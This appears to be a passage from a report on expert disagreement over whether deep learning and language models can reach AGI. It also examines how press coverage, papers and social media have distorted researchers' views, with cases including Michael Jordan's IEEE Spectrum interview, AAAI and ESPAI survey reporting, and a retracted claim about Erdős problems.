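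Dietterich's point about translation is good, because translation involves nested clauses and networks already handled it better than hand-written rules did. LeCun's criticism is less fair, since Marcus had discussed unsupervised learning at some length. But LeCun was right that several of the ten weaknesses applied only to one way of training networks.

Synced reports that three of the field's leaders, Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer advancing rapidly. A month or two earlier, Hinton had told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient for every weight. Marcus quoted this remark in his paper.

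In November 2018 LeCun wrote on Twitter that something was obviously missing, because the field had deep learning but not AGI, and that the interesting question was what was missing. The Next Web's *World-renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018) quotes his prediction that deep learning, which he defined as learning non-linear functions by following gradients, would be "part of the solution". Marcus could have agreed with all of this. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* he complained that LeCun kept presenting him as a late convert to deep learning, although Marcus had given it some credit since 2012.

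### Three debates

In October 2017, Marcus and LeCun debated at NYU how much built-in machinery a learning system needs, a question psychologists have long argued about in infants. According to the announcement, NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, LeCun believed that AI would rely mostly on general learning mechanisms. Marcus held that systems would remain limited without much more built-in machinery for particular domains.

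LeCun's best-known invention makes the contrast less sharp. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position i,

y_i = w₁x_i + w₂x_{i+1} + w₃x_{i+2}

so whatever the network learns about one corner of a picture holds for all the others. LeCun put this assumption into the network by hand, and Marcus praised him for it during the debate. The two were therefore arguing about how much to build in, and neither of them wanted to build in nothing.

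Marcus debated Bengio in December 2019. Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) reports that Marcus framed the question as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to get to AGI. In *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), the blogger gigasquid wrote that Bengio thought deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus thought it needed symbolic methods and ideas from other disciplines.

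Twelve days before the debate, Bengio had given a talk on what he called System 2 deep learning, which the Journal of Petroleum Technology describes as a new generation of networks able to combine known parts in new ways, cope with unfamiliar data and represent causes. Three of Marcus's ten complaints concern these abilities in some form. The two men mostly agreed on what was wrong with the networks of 2019 but disagreed on whether the solution would still be deep learning.

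The debate soon became an argument about terminology. If deep learning is defined broadly enough, almost any successful system that includes a trained network counts in its favour. *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the organiser Montreal.AI's page, lists the exchange that followed. Marcus published a post on 26 December, and Bengio replied the same day. Marcus answered on the 27th, Bengio posted his definition of deep learning, and on 1 January Marcus published an essay partly about terminology.

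The same problem had come up two months before the debate, with a robot hand from OpenAI. The hand solved a Rubik's Cube using a trained network and Kociemba's algorithm, an ordinary program that works out the moves. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, Marcus pointed out that the algorithm had found the solution. Others replied that the robot could have learned to do that too, with more training.

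In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus wrote that he was sympathetic to Bengio's proposals but didn't think they would suffice. He wanted systems with explicit internal models, which record what objects exist, where they are and how they relate, and which the system updates as things change. He used OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to show what happens without one. Given a story in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 continued it with seventeen frogs on the log. When it was asked about clothes that someone had left at the dry cleaner's, its answer was "at my mom's house". Both answers were of the right kind, a number and a place, but were factually wrong.

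Marcus also replied to Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". Sutton took his examples from games, speech and object recognition, which are closed tasks. Marcus doubted that computing power would work as well on open-ended problems, such as improvising an air filter for the astronauts of Apollo 13.

Marcus next debated Danny Lange, who ran AI at the game-software company Unity, in March 2020. In the transcript, MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), Lange rejected hybrids outright and said that copying the mind was like trying to speed up 18th-century transport by building a mechanical horse. Marcus replied that people are the only known example of a system that understands things deeply, so researchers should take that example seriously.

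Marcus and Lange came closest to a testable disagreement over odd failures. Marcus had shown the audience a foam-covered baseball that a classifier labelled as espresso. He said developers could add foamy baseballs to the training data, but there would always be cases nobody had thought of. Lange answered that the systems fooled this way had seen only 10 or 20 million images, far too few, and that simulations could supply many more. If Lange was right, such failures should become rarer as data sets grow, even for kinds of object that nobody added on purpose.

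The blogger Scott Alexander later made a similar case about language models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he recalled that updates had quickly fixed most of the mistakes on Marcus's published lists. Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think that they had gained a cognitive model of the world.

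Both claims can be true, and the lists aren't enough to decide between them. Once a critic publishes an example, it may end up in the next model's training data. And if a rising share of correct answers isn't evidence of an internal model, a falling share wouldn't be evidence against one. A fair test would need new questions, or a way to look inside the network for a record of where the frogs are.

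### The doubters of 2025 and 2026

Like Marcus, some of the people who had helped build the field had doubts by 2025. Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy explained theirs that autumn in long recorded conversations with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutton's objection surprised many listeners because people who favour scaling often quote his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal by which to tell whether its actions worked. He saw this as consistent with the essay, because text is human knowledge and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that start from human knowledge. Reasoning models already learn from experience to a limited extent, since they are trained on whether their answers are correct. But this training mostly uses problems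 that a computer can check, and it usually ends before anyone uses the product.

Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and Tesla, pointed to the same gap, saying that a user can't teach a model something one day and expect it to remember it the next, the way a new employee would. He considered the remaining problems solvable and put AGI about a decade away, a judgement he based on experience rather than calculation. The blogger at dailyplanet, drawing on an essay by Marcus, presented Sutton and Karpathy as vindicating Marcus. That description fits Karpathy poorly, because expecting AGI in ten years is pessimistic only compared with the views common in San Francisco.

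Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to promote scaling, complained that models do far better on tests than in use. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It introduced a second bug, and when he pointed that out, it brought back the first. He concluded that these models generalise much worse than people and that the period when scale alone brought progress was over.

LeCun has made the most technical argument. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

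P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The formula is right, but it assumes that models never recover from an error, which is doubtful because reasoning models often go back and correct mistakes. If a model corrects 99 out of 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance for 1,000 tokens rises to about 90%. The argument then depends on how well models correct themselves, which researchers can measure.

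LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much information through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and he concludes that machines need to learn from video and from acting in the world. Marcus considered a version of this argument in 2020 and was unconvinced, noting that blind children learn language and build rich models of the world without any visual input. The two are the best-known critics of language models, but they disagree about the remedy, since LeCun wants networks that learn a model of the world by themselves and Marcus wants systems that use symbols.

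Neither of them doubts that AGI is possible. In December 2025 Marcus told an audience that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution, but AGI could (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

### The case for continued progress

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the other side's main argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that every few months the public decides that AI is "hitting a wall" or that a breakthrough has changed everything, while its abilities have grown smoothly throughout. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without help. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei added that within four years models had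 gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

A long and steady trend is good evidence, and critics have announced its end several times. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who collected extracts from the essay, was more sceptical that the trend was smooth. He compared it with Moore's law, an old rule about computer chips that people kept reinterpreting so that it would still hold. The trend also isn't evidence against Sutton's or Karpathy's view. If the missing ability is learning on the job, and the usual tests don't measure it, scores can climb for years without showing whether AI systems have acquired it.

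Hinton replies more directly to Sutton, arguing that nobody can predict the next word of a good answer really well without understanding the question, so training a network to predict text forces it to understand. This argument is stronger for proofs, which a model can't continue without following the mathematics, than for many everyday sentences, which it can finish from common word patterns.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is harder to classify because he claims great and growing ability for AI, but not human-like intelligence. He published "An Alien Mind" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he wrote that AI is "grown, more than designed", that experiments often surprise the developers, and that AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour. A researcher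 could accept Marcus's complaint that nobody knows how these systems work and, like Pachocki, see it as a reason for caution about their power.

### Who changed their minds

Several of these people had said something different a few years earlier, and most of them gave a reason.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2017: back-propagation probably needs replacing | 2023: it may learn better than the brain does | Language models know far more than any person, with perhaps a hundredth of the connections |
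| Bengio | Human-level AI is a few decades to a century away | 2023: within two decades, possibly a few years | The leap to systems such as ChatGPT |
| François Chollet | 2024: language models alone won't lead to AGI | 2025: AGI in about five years, not ten | Reasoning models that adapt to new puzzles |
| Sutskever | Scaling brings reliable progress | 2025: scaling alone is no longer enough | A limited supply of text, and failures in everyday use |

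Chollet's case is the most instructive because he himself devised the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (the grid puzzles that Melanie Mitchell mentioned in 2023). In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 76% on a private set of these puzzles, or 88% with far more computing power. Earlier language models had scored around 5%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, though he didn't call it AGI, and he still thinks deep learning needs to be combined with a search for short programs that explain the examples.

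Hinton's evidence is weaker than it sounds. A connection in the brain isn't the same kind of thing as a weight in a network, and a language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. Its wide knowledge may reflect more training data rather than a better way of learning.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

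Marcus replied on the day of the launch with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepted reports that the model was a real advance, and he found one feature "extraordinarily vindicating". While solving puzzles in the third version of Chollet's test, Astra wrote compact symbolic notes recording the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts, then used them to plan. These notes closely resemble the explicit, updatable model of the world that Marcus had asked for in 2020.

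Lange had earlier said that he and Marcus disagreed over whether engineers give intelligence to a system or the system learns it. Marcus was right that symbols would be useful. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no programmer wrote Astra's notation for it, and believers in deep learning would also have hoped for a system that learns to invent symbols when it needs them. Marcus noted that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the model works.

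He did not accept that Astra is AGI. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar warning from the organisation that runs the test, that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-endedness of the world. Astra's headline score of 99.9% depended on extra software designed around OpenAI's model, and with neutral software it scored 62.7%.

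Marcus then criticised Huang for giving "no evidence and no definitions" and offered ten criteria of his own, of which he thought Astra met one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The consultancy Forrester fairly objected in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of these criteria look more like superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped to write a different definition, which scores systems on ten areas of human cognition. His new criteria are harder to meet than that definition.

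### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly everyone in these arguments has a financial interest in one answer to the question. Amodei, Brockman and Huang need investors and customers to believe in rapid progress. Quartz read Amodei's essay partly as "a positioning statement", and Tom's Hardware found the timing of Pachocki's warning suspicious because OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper rivals. Lange's employer sold the simulated environments he recommended.

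Critics have interests too. Marcus ran a company called Robust.AI while he was arguing for robust AI, and he has staked his reputation on deep learning being limited. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the world models he says are missing. Sutskever runs a company that can't outspend its rivals and needs investors to believe that ideas matter more than scale. Chollet co-founded a laboratory that combines deep learning with program search.

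An interest doesn't make a claim false, but it does make the claim less informative. By Bayes' rule,

odds after hearing a statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more attention than statements that serve it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company head would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the prediction would multiply the odds by 1.5, moving a listener who started at 50% to 60%. If the same person would admit to a serious flaw in the company's product 20% of the time if the flaw existed and 2% of the time if it didn't, the admission would multiply the odds by 10, moving the listener from 50% to 91%. LeCun criticised language models while Meta was spending billions on them. Marcus had much less to gain by calling Astra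 a genuine advance than by calling it a vindication.

Money is only one source of bias. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that many researchers sincerely believe their predictions, and attribute this overconfidence to the field's history and habits. For decades, sceptics told neural network researchers that their method couldn't do various things, and the researchers proved them wrong. So when someone tells them that AI can't predict crime or job performance, they expect to be proved right again.

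Narayanan and Kapoor also blame a central dogma, the belief that any new problem needs only more training examples. They say this belief leads researchers to treat all problems as alike and to regard doctors or social workers as suppliers of labels. They add that because the field developed around tasks such as choosing advertisements, where mistakes do little harm, researchers tend to call a problem solved when a system does well in the laboratory.

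One reader, who had co-written a paper on benchmarks that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, largely agreed with them but objected to their description of language and vision as highly circumscribed, like chess. The reader argued that language only looks that way to people without expertise in it, which is the same kind of complaint Narayanan and Kapoor had made themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also corrected their statement that leading researchers were surprised to hear that AI is bad at predicting the future. They later explained that these researchers were surprised by how low the accuracy is for social outcomes and how seldom complex methods beat simple statistics.

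Their account is persuasive as psychology, but it can't show that a particular forecast is wrong. A researcher who learned from experience to distrust sceptics may have learned the right lesson. The account also applies to symbolic researchers, who have their own memories of losing and their own reasons to expect deep learning to fall out of favour. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, a 1969 book attacking neural networks helped to bring on the first collapse in AI funding, and the second came partly because symbolic AI relied on specialised computers that became obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing a book against AI hype when they made this argument, so they had a stake in the debate too.

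### What a signature shows

Researchers who disagree about deep learning can still sign the same joint statement. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Marcus both signed it, though three years earlier they had argued about whether deep learning could reach AGI. Their signatures don't show that either had changed his mind. Someone can want a pause because they think AI is about to become very capable, or because they think it is unreliable and companies are selling it anyway.

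The second well-known statement of that year, only 22 words long, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei signed it. People who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it sincerely, though they would have entered very different numbers in ESPAI.

A survey also records those who disagree. The results of the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, for instance, include the people who rejected the statement on scaling. Nobody publishes how many people declined to sign a petition or never heard of it, so a thousand names could represent most of a field or a small part of it. A petition also differs from an anonymous questionnaire because its drafters adjust the wording until the people they most want will accept it, and because signatures are public, so refusing to sign can have consequences.

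*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 joint statement on the pace of AI development, requires the same caution, as does the AI executives' joint call for a slowdown that Live Science mentions. A company head may sign such a call out of fear of the technology, or because a slowdown that binds everyone would hurt the company less than slowing down alone.

Co-writing a paper commits people to more than signing a one-sentence statement does. In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint paper on a possible intelligence explosion, endorsing an argument that others can check step by step. But readers can't tell which of them would have made stronger claims alone and which insisted on the qualifications.

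The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, presents a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as all plausible. Describing the disagreement this way is more honest than combining many opinions into a compromise sentence, but the report doesn't say how many of the contributors expect each outcome or who they are.

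## How faithfully press, papers and informal channels convey what experts think

Most people learn what AI researchers think from a headline, a sentence in someone else's paper or a social media post, rather than from the survey questions or the full interview, and the meaning can change with each retelling. Readers can check for changes when the original survives. In the best-documented cases, the quotations and percentages were mostly reproduced accurately, and the distortion was in the title, the opening sentence or the words around a number.

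### Michael I. Jordan and IEEE Spectrum

Michael I. Jordan, the most sceptical of the seven researchers who took questions on Reddit, explained his views there on 10 September 2014 and again on 3 October, when Lee Gomes interviewed him for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. On 22 October, Jordan published a reply complaining about how the interview presented his views.

Jordan began the Reddit answer that FastML reprinted with praise. He was "totally happy" that machine learning was beginning to affect real-world problems, and he called convolutional networks "just a plain good idea". He also liked the new name "deep learning". To him, "deep" only meant that a system has layers, which is common in engineering. He ended with his doubts about using the networks in industry.

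Gomes (2014) opened the interview *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* by asking about misinformation on deep learning and related subjects. Jordan answered that deep learning was "largely a rebranding of neural networks" and that the supposed link with neuroscience was "patently false". He had welcomed the rebranding on Reddit, but in the interview the word reads like an accusation. His opinion need not have changed, because a question about what people get wrong is more likely to draw criticism than praise. He may also have been more positive in parts that were left out, since Gomes later wrote that the transcript covered barely half of their discussion.

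The title and the opening paragraph changed more than the interview itself did.

| Subject | Title or opening paragraph | Jordan in the interview | Jordan's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | "Delusions" and "boondoggles" | Without error bars, analysts will make many false discoveries, and hype will end in a "big-data winter" | Big data is "a transformative topic" and no delusion |
| Bridges | Overeager use of big data will probably cause disasters like an epidemic of collapsing bridges | If people build thousands of bridges without science, many fall down | The analogy "didn't come out quite right", because people had to build bridges before they knew the principles |
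| Brain-like chips | Probably "a fool's errand" | The work rests on faith, with "no clear reason" to expect success | Such work is reasonable and even exciting, though he would start with algorithms |
| Computer vision | No further along than physics when Newton sat under his apple tree | The falling apple taught people something important, but not all of physics | No comment |

The row on computer vision shows how shortening a claim can change its meaning. Jordan was saying that researchers had solved an important class of problems and that many harder ones remained. Gomes's summary keeps the comparison with Newton but leaves out the solved problems, so it sounds as though the field had hardly started.

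In a reply reprinted by Lev-Ari (2014) in *Michael I. Jordan*, Jordan wrote that the magazine had chosen the title of his interview without his knowledge, and he thought it had done so to attract readers. He also complained that the interviewer kept pushing him towards black-and-white opinions on questions where the only reasonable answer was "gray". But he accepted that the core of the article was "actually me in my own words".

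Gomes replied in the comments on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, where a contributor called Bob had presented the affair as another example of inaccurate journalism. Gomes said he had taped the interview and sent Jordan the edited text, which Jordan returned with a few minor corrections. Jordan did not see the headline, which an editor at the magazine wrote, or the introduction, which Gomes wrote. Gomes defended both by listing some of Jordan's harsher remarks. He added that he would happily have shown Jordan the headline and introduction, and that changing a word or two would have prevented the dispute.

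Gomes is right that nobody misquoted Jordan. He is less convincing about the headline, because none of the remarks he listed amounts to calling big data a delusion. Jordan predicted a backlash within two to five years, but he also told Gomes that the field would keep advancing "because it's real, and it's needed". Jordan's reply about brain-like chips is noticeably milder than the interview he had approved. It looks more like a second thought than a correction, which suggests that an expert's later account of what he meant is not always the better record of what he said.

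Others then repeated the introduction as if Jordan had written it. On the technology site Slashdot, agent elevator wrote in *Machine Learning Expert Michael Jordan On the Delusions of Big Data* that Jordan was "basically saying" the three things in Gomes's opening paragraph, including the line about a fool's errand. But the correction also spread quickly through informal channels. The blog post *Thoughts regarding Michael Jordan* (2014) gained a note about Jordan's displeasure on 23 October, one day after he published his reply.

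Gelman read the statements from both sides and thought they were all much the same. Anyone trying to find out what Jordan thought deep learning could do in 2014 mainly needs to distinguish "many hard problems remain" from "we have barely begun", though the difference can look like a matter of tone to readers outside the field.

### The AAAI question about current approaches

Francesca Rossi, the president of AAAI, wrote in the introduction to its 2025 report that coverage of AI research in the press and on social media often contains contradictory statements that confuse readers. Coverage of the report's own survey soon included more such statements. Much of it concerned the 76% of respondents who doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

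Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the survey question as being about scaling up large language models. The Decoder mentioned language models in its headline but correctly referred to "existing AI systems" in the article. The AFP story in Fortune kept almost exactly the right wording, but then used the result to support Yann LeCun's statement that language models alone would not reach human level.

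AFP's inference is sound. Let C be the event that scaling up some current approach produces AGI, and L the event that scaling up language models does. Since L is one of the ways in which C can happen,

P(L) ≤ P(C)

and a respondent who thinks C unlikely has to think L unlikely too. So at least 76% of respondents should have doubted that language models would be enough. The true share could be higher, because someone might have expected success from another current approach, such as programs that learn by trial and error.

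Most respondents doubted current AI approaches, including methods other than language models. When an article replaces "current AI approaches" with "language models", readers may conclude that researchers have given up on chatbots but trust the other methods already in use. Researchers then seem more optimistic about deep learning as a whole than they were, despite the gloomy headlines.

Other articles overstated the answer. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that, according to 76% of respondents, scaling up current approaches "will not be sufficient", which turns a judgement about probability into a flat denial. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* described the question accurately, but its headline called the investment a "dead end". Live Science used the same phrase and added that money would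 not get the companies out of it.

AAAI had asked about AGI, not about whether the investment was worthwhile. A company can make a lot of money from a system that falls well short of human ability. Thomas Dietterich, who served on AAAI's panel, told Live Science that many AI start-ups might fail but some would probably be "wildly successful". The Decoder also reports that 70% of respondents opposed a research pause that would last until safety mechanisms were in place.

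Press coverage could also mislead readers about who had spoken. Gizmodo referred to "a panel of hundreds", although 24 people sat on the panel and the hundreds were survey respondents. Live Science called the respondents "industry experts", but two-thirds of them worked mainly at universities. It also credited "the survey experts" with an argument about basic flaws in the design of current models, but the only person it quoted in support was Stuart Russell, whom it had interviewed separately.

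Live Science handled one of the percentages in a similar way. It described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched expensive American models at much lower cost, then wrote that "for these reasons" 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI did not match reality. The 79% figure is real, and Gizmodo also reports it. But the journalist supplied the reasons, and respondents could have had different ones. A correct figure can make an explanation like this look better supported than it is.

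### What ESPAI asked about extinction

The most quoted result from ESPAI, apart from the date for HLMI, is the median 5% chance of a catastrophe. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 each respondent randomly received one of three versions of the question, which AI Impacts lists in its *FAQ*.

| What would cause the outcome | Share of respondents who answered | Median answer |
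|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | About half | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | About a quarter | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |

Respondents also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of HLMI. The worst category was "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example, and its median was also 5%.

The answers in the table are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. Separate groups answered the questions, so this doesn't mean anyone contradicted themselves. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. As a result, one journalist can cite the survey for "5%" and another for "10%".

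The choice between median and mean makes an even bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, gives both for the first version of the question. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures and raised the mean to 16.2%. Reporting that "the average researcher" sees a 16% risk is therefore as true to the data as reporting 5%, although the typical respondent gave a much lower figure than the mean.

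Journalists most often drop the words about disempowerment. For any one respondent,

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

so the answer is only an upper limit on the chance that everyone dies. A world in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost all control over their future could count towards the 5%. Katja Grace explains that the organisers chose the broader wording because they wanted to include outcomes that would effectively be the end of humanity. She adds that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, which suggests that literal extinction may account for a small part of the total. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

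AI Impacts announced the survey results on social media in January 2024. Its post, which DailyAI reproduced, gave a median of 5% or more for "human extinction or similar". BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* left out "or similar" and told readers that, according to over 1,500 researchers, "there is a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction.

BroBible's sentence also presented the median of a widely spread set of guesses as a single estimate shared by the whole group. Its number of researchers is puzzling too, but may refer to those who gave 5% or more, who must have made up at least half of the 2,778 respondents. The article later quotes the survey's own summary at length, including the careful phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction", so readers who continued past the first paragraph would have found the correction.

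TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, aired an even looser version in autumn 2026. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, described the median view among the researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He added the condition "if we keep building it", which is not in any version of the question.

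In the 2023 round, only the version about losing control had a median of 10%. Scher may have been thinking of the 2024 round, which AI Impacts had recently published, but "kills us all" doesn't match the wording in either round. He was speaking from memory, and viewers could tell from his "sort of" and "something like" that the figure was rough, but not that it included outcomes in which people survive.

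Academic papers handle the result unevenly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the whole question before comparing the researchers with the Harvard audience, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. It then lists reasons the two groups may not be comparable, including an audience that chose to attend, the added word "unimpeded" in the question, a choice of ranges instead of free numbers, and a gap of more than two years. Newspapers seldom have room for a paragraph of such detail.

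Sarma and colleagues are less careful with ESPAI's date for HLMI. They give the wrong definition in one place, and they call 2047 a "median estimate", although it comes from the averaged curve, not the median respondent. Few readers of a policy review would notice, because both figures are a kind of middle value, but anyone who repeats the phrase will describe a result that AI Impacts did not publish.

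### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the LEAP survey, misstated one of its own results in the first LEAP report, in November 2025. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to vote for the rapid scenario in 2030, but the institute presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

The mistake is tempting because both quantities are percentages attached to the same scenario. Suppose that an expert gives the rapid scenario a probability p of being the best match. If it is, she expects a share a of the panel to vote for it, and if it isn't, she expects a share b to vote for it anyway. Her forecast of the vote is then

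s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and her probability is

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

The two figures are equal in every case only if the whole panel votes correctly, meaning a is 100% and b is 0%. Under other assumptions, a forecast of 23% leads to very different probabilities.

| Votes for "rapid" if it is the best match (a) | Votes for "rapid" if it is not (b) | Implied probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
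| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

These values of a and b are invented. The organisers did not ask for them, so nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the published forecast. The error could have made the panel look more or less confident in rapid progress than it was.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, much of the credit goes to a user called titotal, who also published a full explanation of the error. The institute then changed page 32 of the report to give the share of panelists who "will say" that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario, and made the same correction to its announcement on the forum.

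The readers had no official role in reviewing the report, but they knew the original question and had a public place to object. The institute also corrected the report itself, so anyone who opens it today sees the right version. IEEE Spectrum still has the title that Jordan complained about, and its readers have to find his reply elsewhere. LEAP's correction can't change copies that people downloaded earlier or articles that had already repeated the 23% as a probability.

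### The claim about Erdős problems

Errors can also start in informal channels. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, some of which experts have tried to solve for decades. Solving ten of them would have been strong evidence that a deep learning system could do original mathematics.

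Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that tracks the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had made a similar announcement, acknowledged that the model had found existing solutions but argued that this was still valuable because searching the literature is hard.

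The post that Weil was sharing correctly described the problems as "listed as open", but he changed this to "previously unsolved", which was wrong. Headline writers make the same kind of small change, but here a senior employee of the company made it himself and published it directly to his readers. An editor might have asked a mathematician what "open" meant.

On the other hand, the correction took only a day or two and came from the person who knew most about the list. If the claim had appeared in a newspaper, Bloom would have had to write to the editor and wait. But deleting a post leaves no correction in its place, and people who had seen the claim or saved a screenshot could go on repeating it. The episode shows that GPT-5 had not done what Weil claimed in October 2025, but it is not evidence of what later models can or cannot do.

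An expert's own words are therefore reliable evidence of what the expert claimed, but the claim may still be wrong. Jordan's AMA answers didn't need this kind of checking because he was describing his own opinions and experience. Weil made a factual claim about mathematics, which other people could and did check.

### How long results take to appear

Some reports are faithful but come out so late that readers mistake an old opinion for a current one. AI Impacts ran the 2023 ESPAI survey of researchers in October of that year and posted the paper online in January 2024. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the version by Grace and colleagues in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered.

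The survey's results were available 21 months before the journal published them. Grace defends releasing results before peer review, arguing that people are much more interested in them while they are new and that the journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey. Still, anyone who used the early version relied on results that had received less outside checking.

The 2024 round had no early version. Researchers answered it in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In July 2025 a forum user asked for a survey more recent than the 2023 round, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Three months later she introduced her *FAQ* with the words "results coming soon!", which a reader eventually quoted to remind her.

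A delay of 21 months matters when opinion can change as fast as it did before the 2023 round. The researchers who answered in December 2024 had seen the first reasoning models, but not GPT-5 or the agents of 2026. A news article from September 2026 that says "researchers expect" HLMI by 2042 presents a forecast from the end of 2024 as current. Adding the survey date would correct this and take only three or four words.

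Retellings can also keep old results circulating after newer ones exist. In the summer of 2025, a journalist looking for ESPAI's latest figures would have found those from 2023, and anyone who cited that journalist's article a year later would have been using figures almost three years old. Reddit sessions and social media posts don't have this problem, since readers see them immediately and they are usually dated.

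### How scientists rate their own coverage

Researchers have studied the accuracy of science news for decades, mostly by asking the scientists who appear in it. The results vary greatly with the questions asked.

For *News Source Perceptions of Accuracy of Science Coverage* (1974), Tankard and Ryan sent newspaper articles to the scientists named in them, with a long checklist of possible errors. The scientists found fewer than one article in ten free of error and ticked an average of about six kinds of error per article. Many complaints were about omissions, such as missing details of how a study worked, which an editor might consider necessary cuts.

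*Interactions with the Mass Media* (Peters, Brossard and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 1,354 epidemiologists and stem cell researchers in five countries. Of them, 57% were mostly pleased with their latest appearance in the media and 6% were mostly dissatisfied. Yet about nine in ten considered the risk of being misquoted an important reason to avoid journalists.

The two studies are compatible. A checklist prompts scientists to look for faults, and a scientist who finds several in an article can still be glad it appeared. The fear of misquotation may come more from colleagues' stories than from personal experience. Neither study covered AI, and the older one dates from when newspapers had different staff and deadlines. Still, they suggest that Jordan's objections were typical, though unusually strong.

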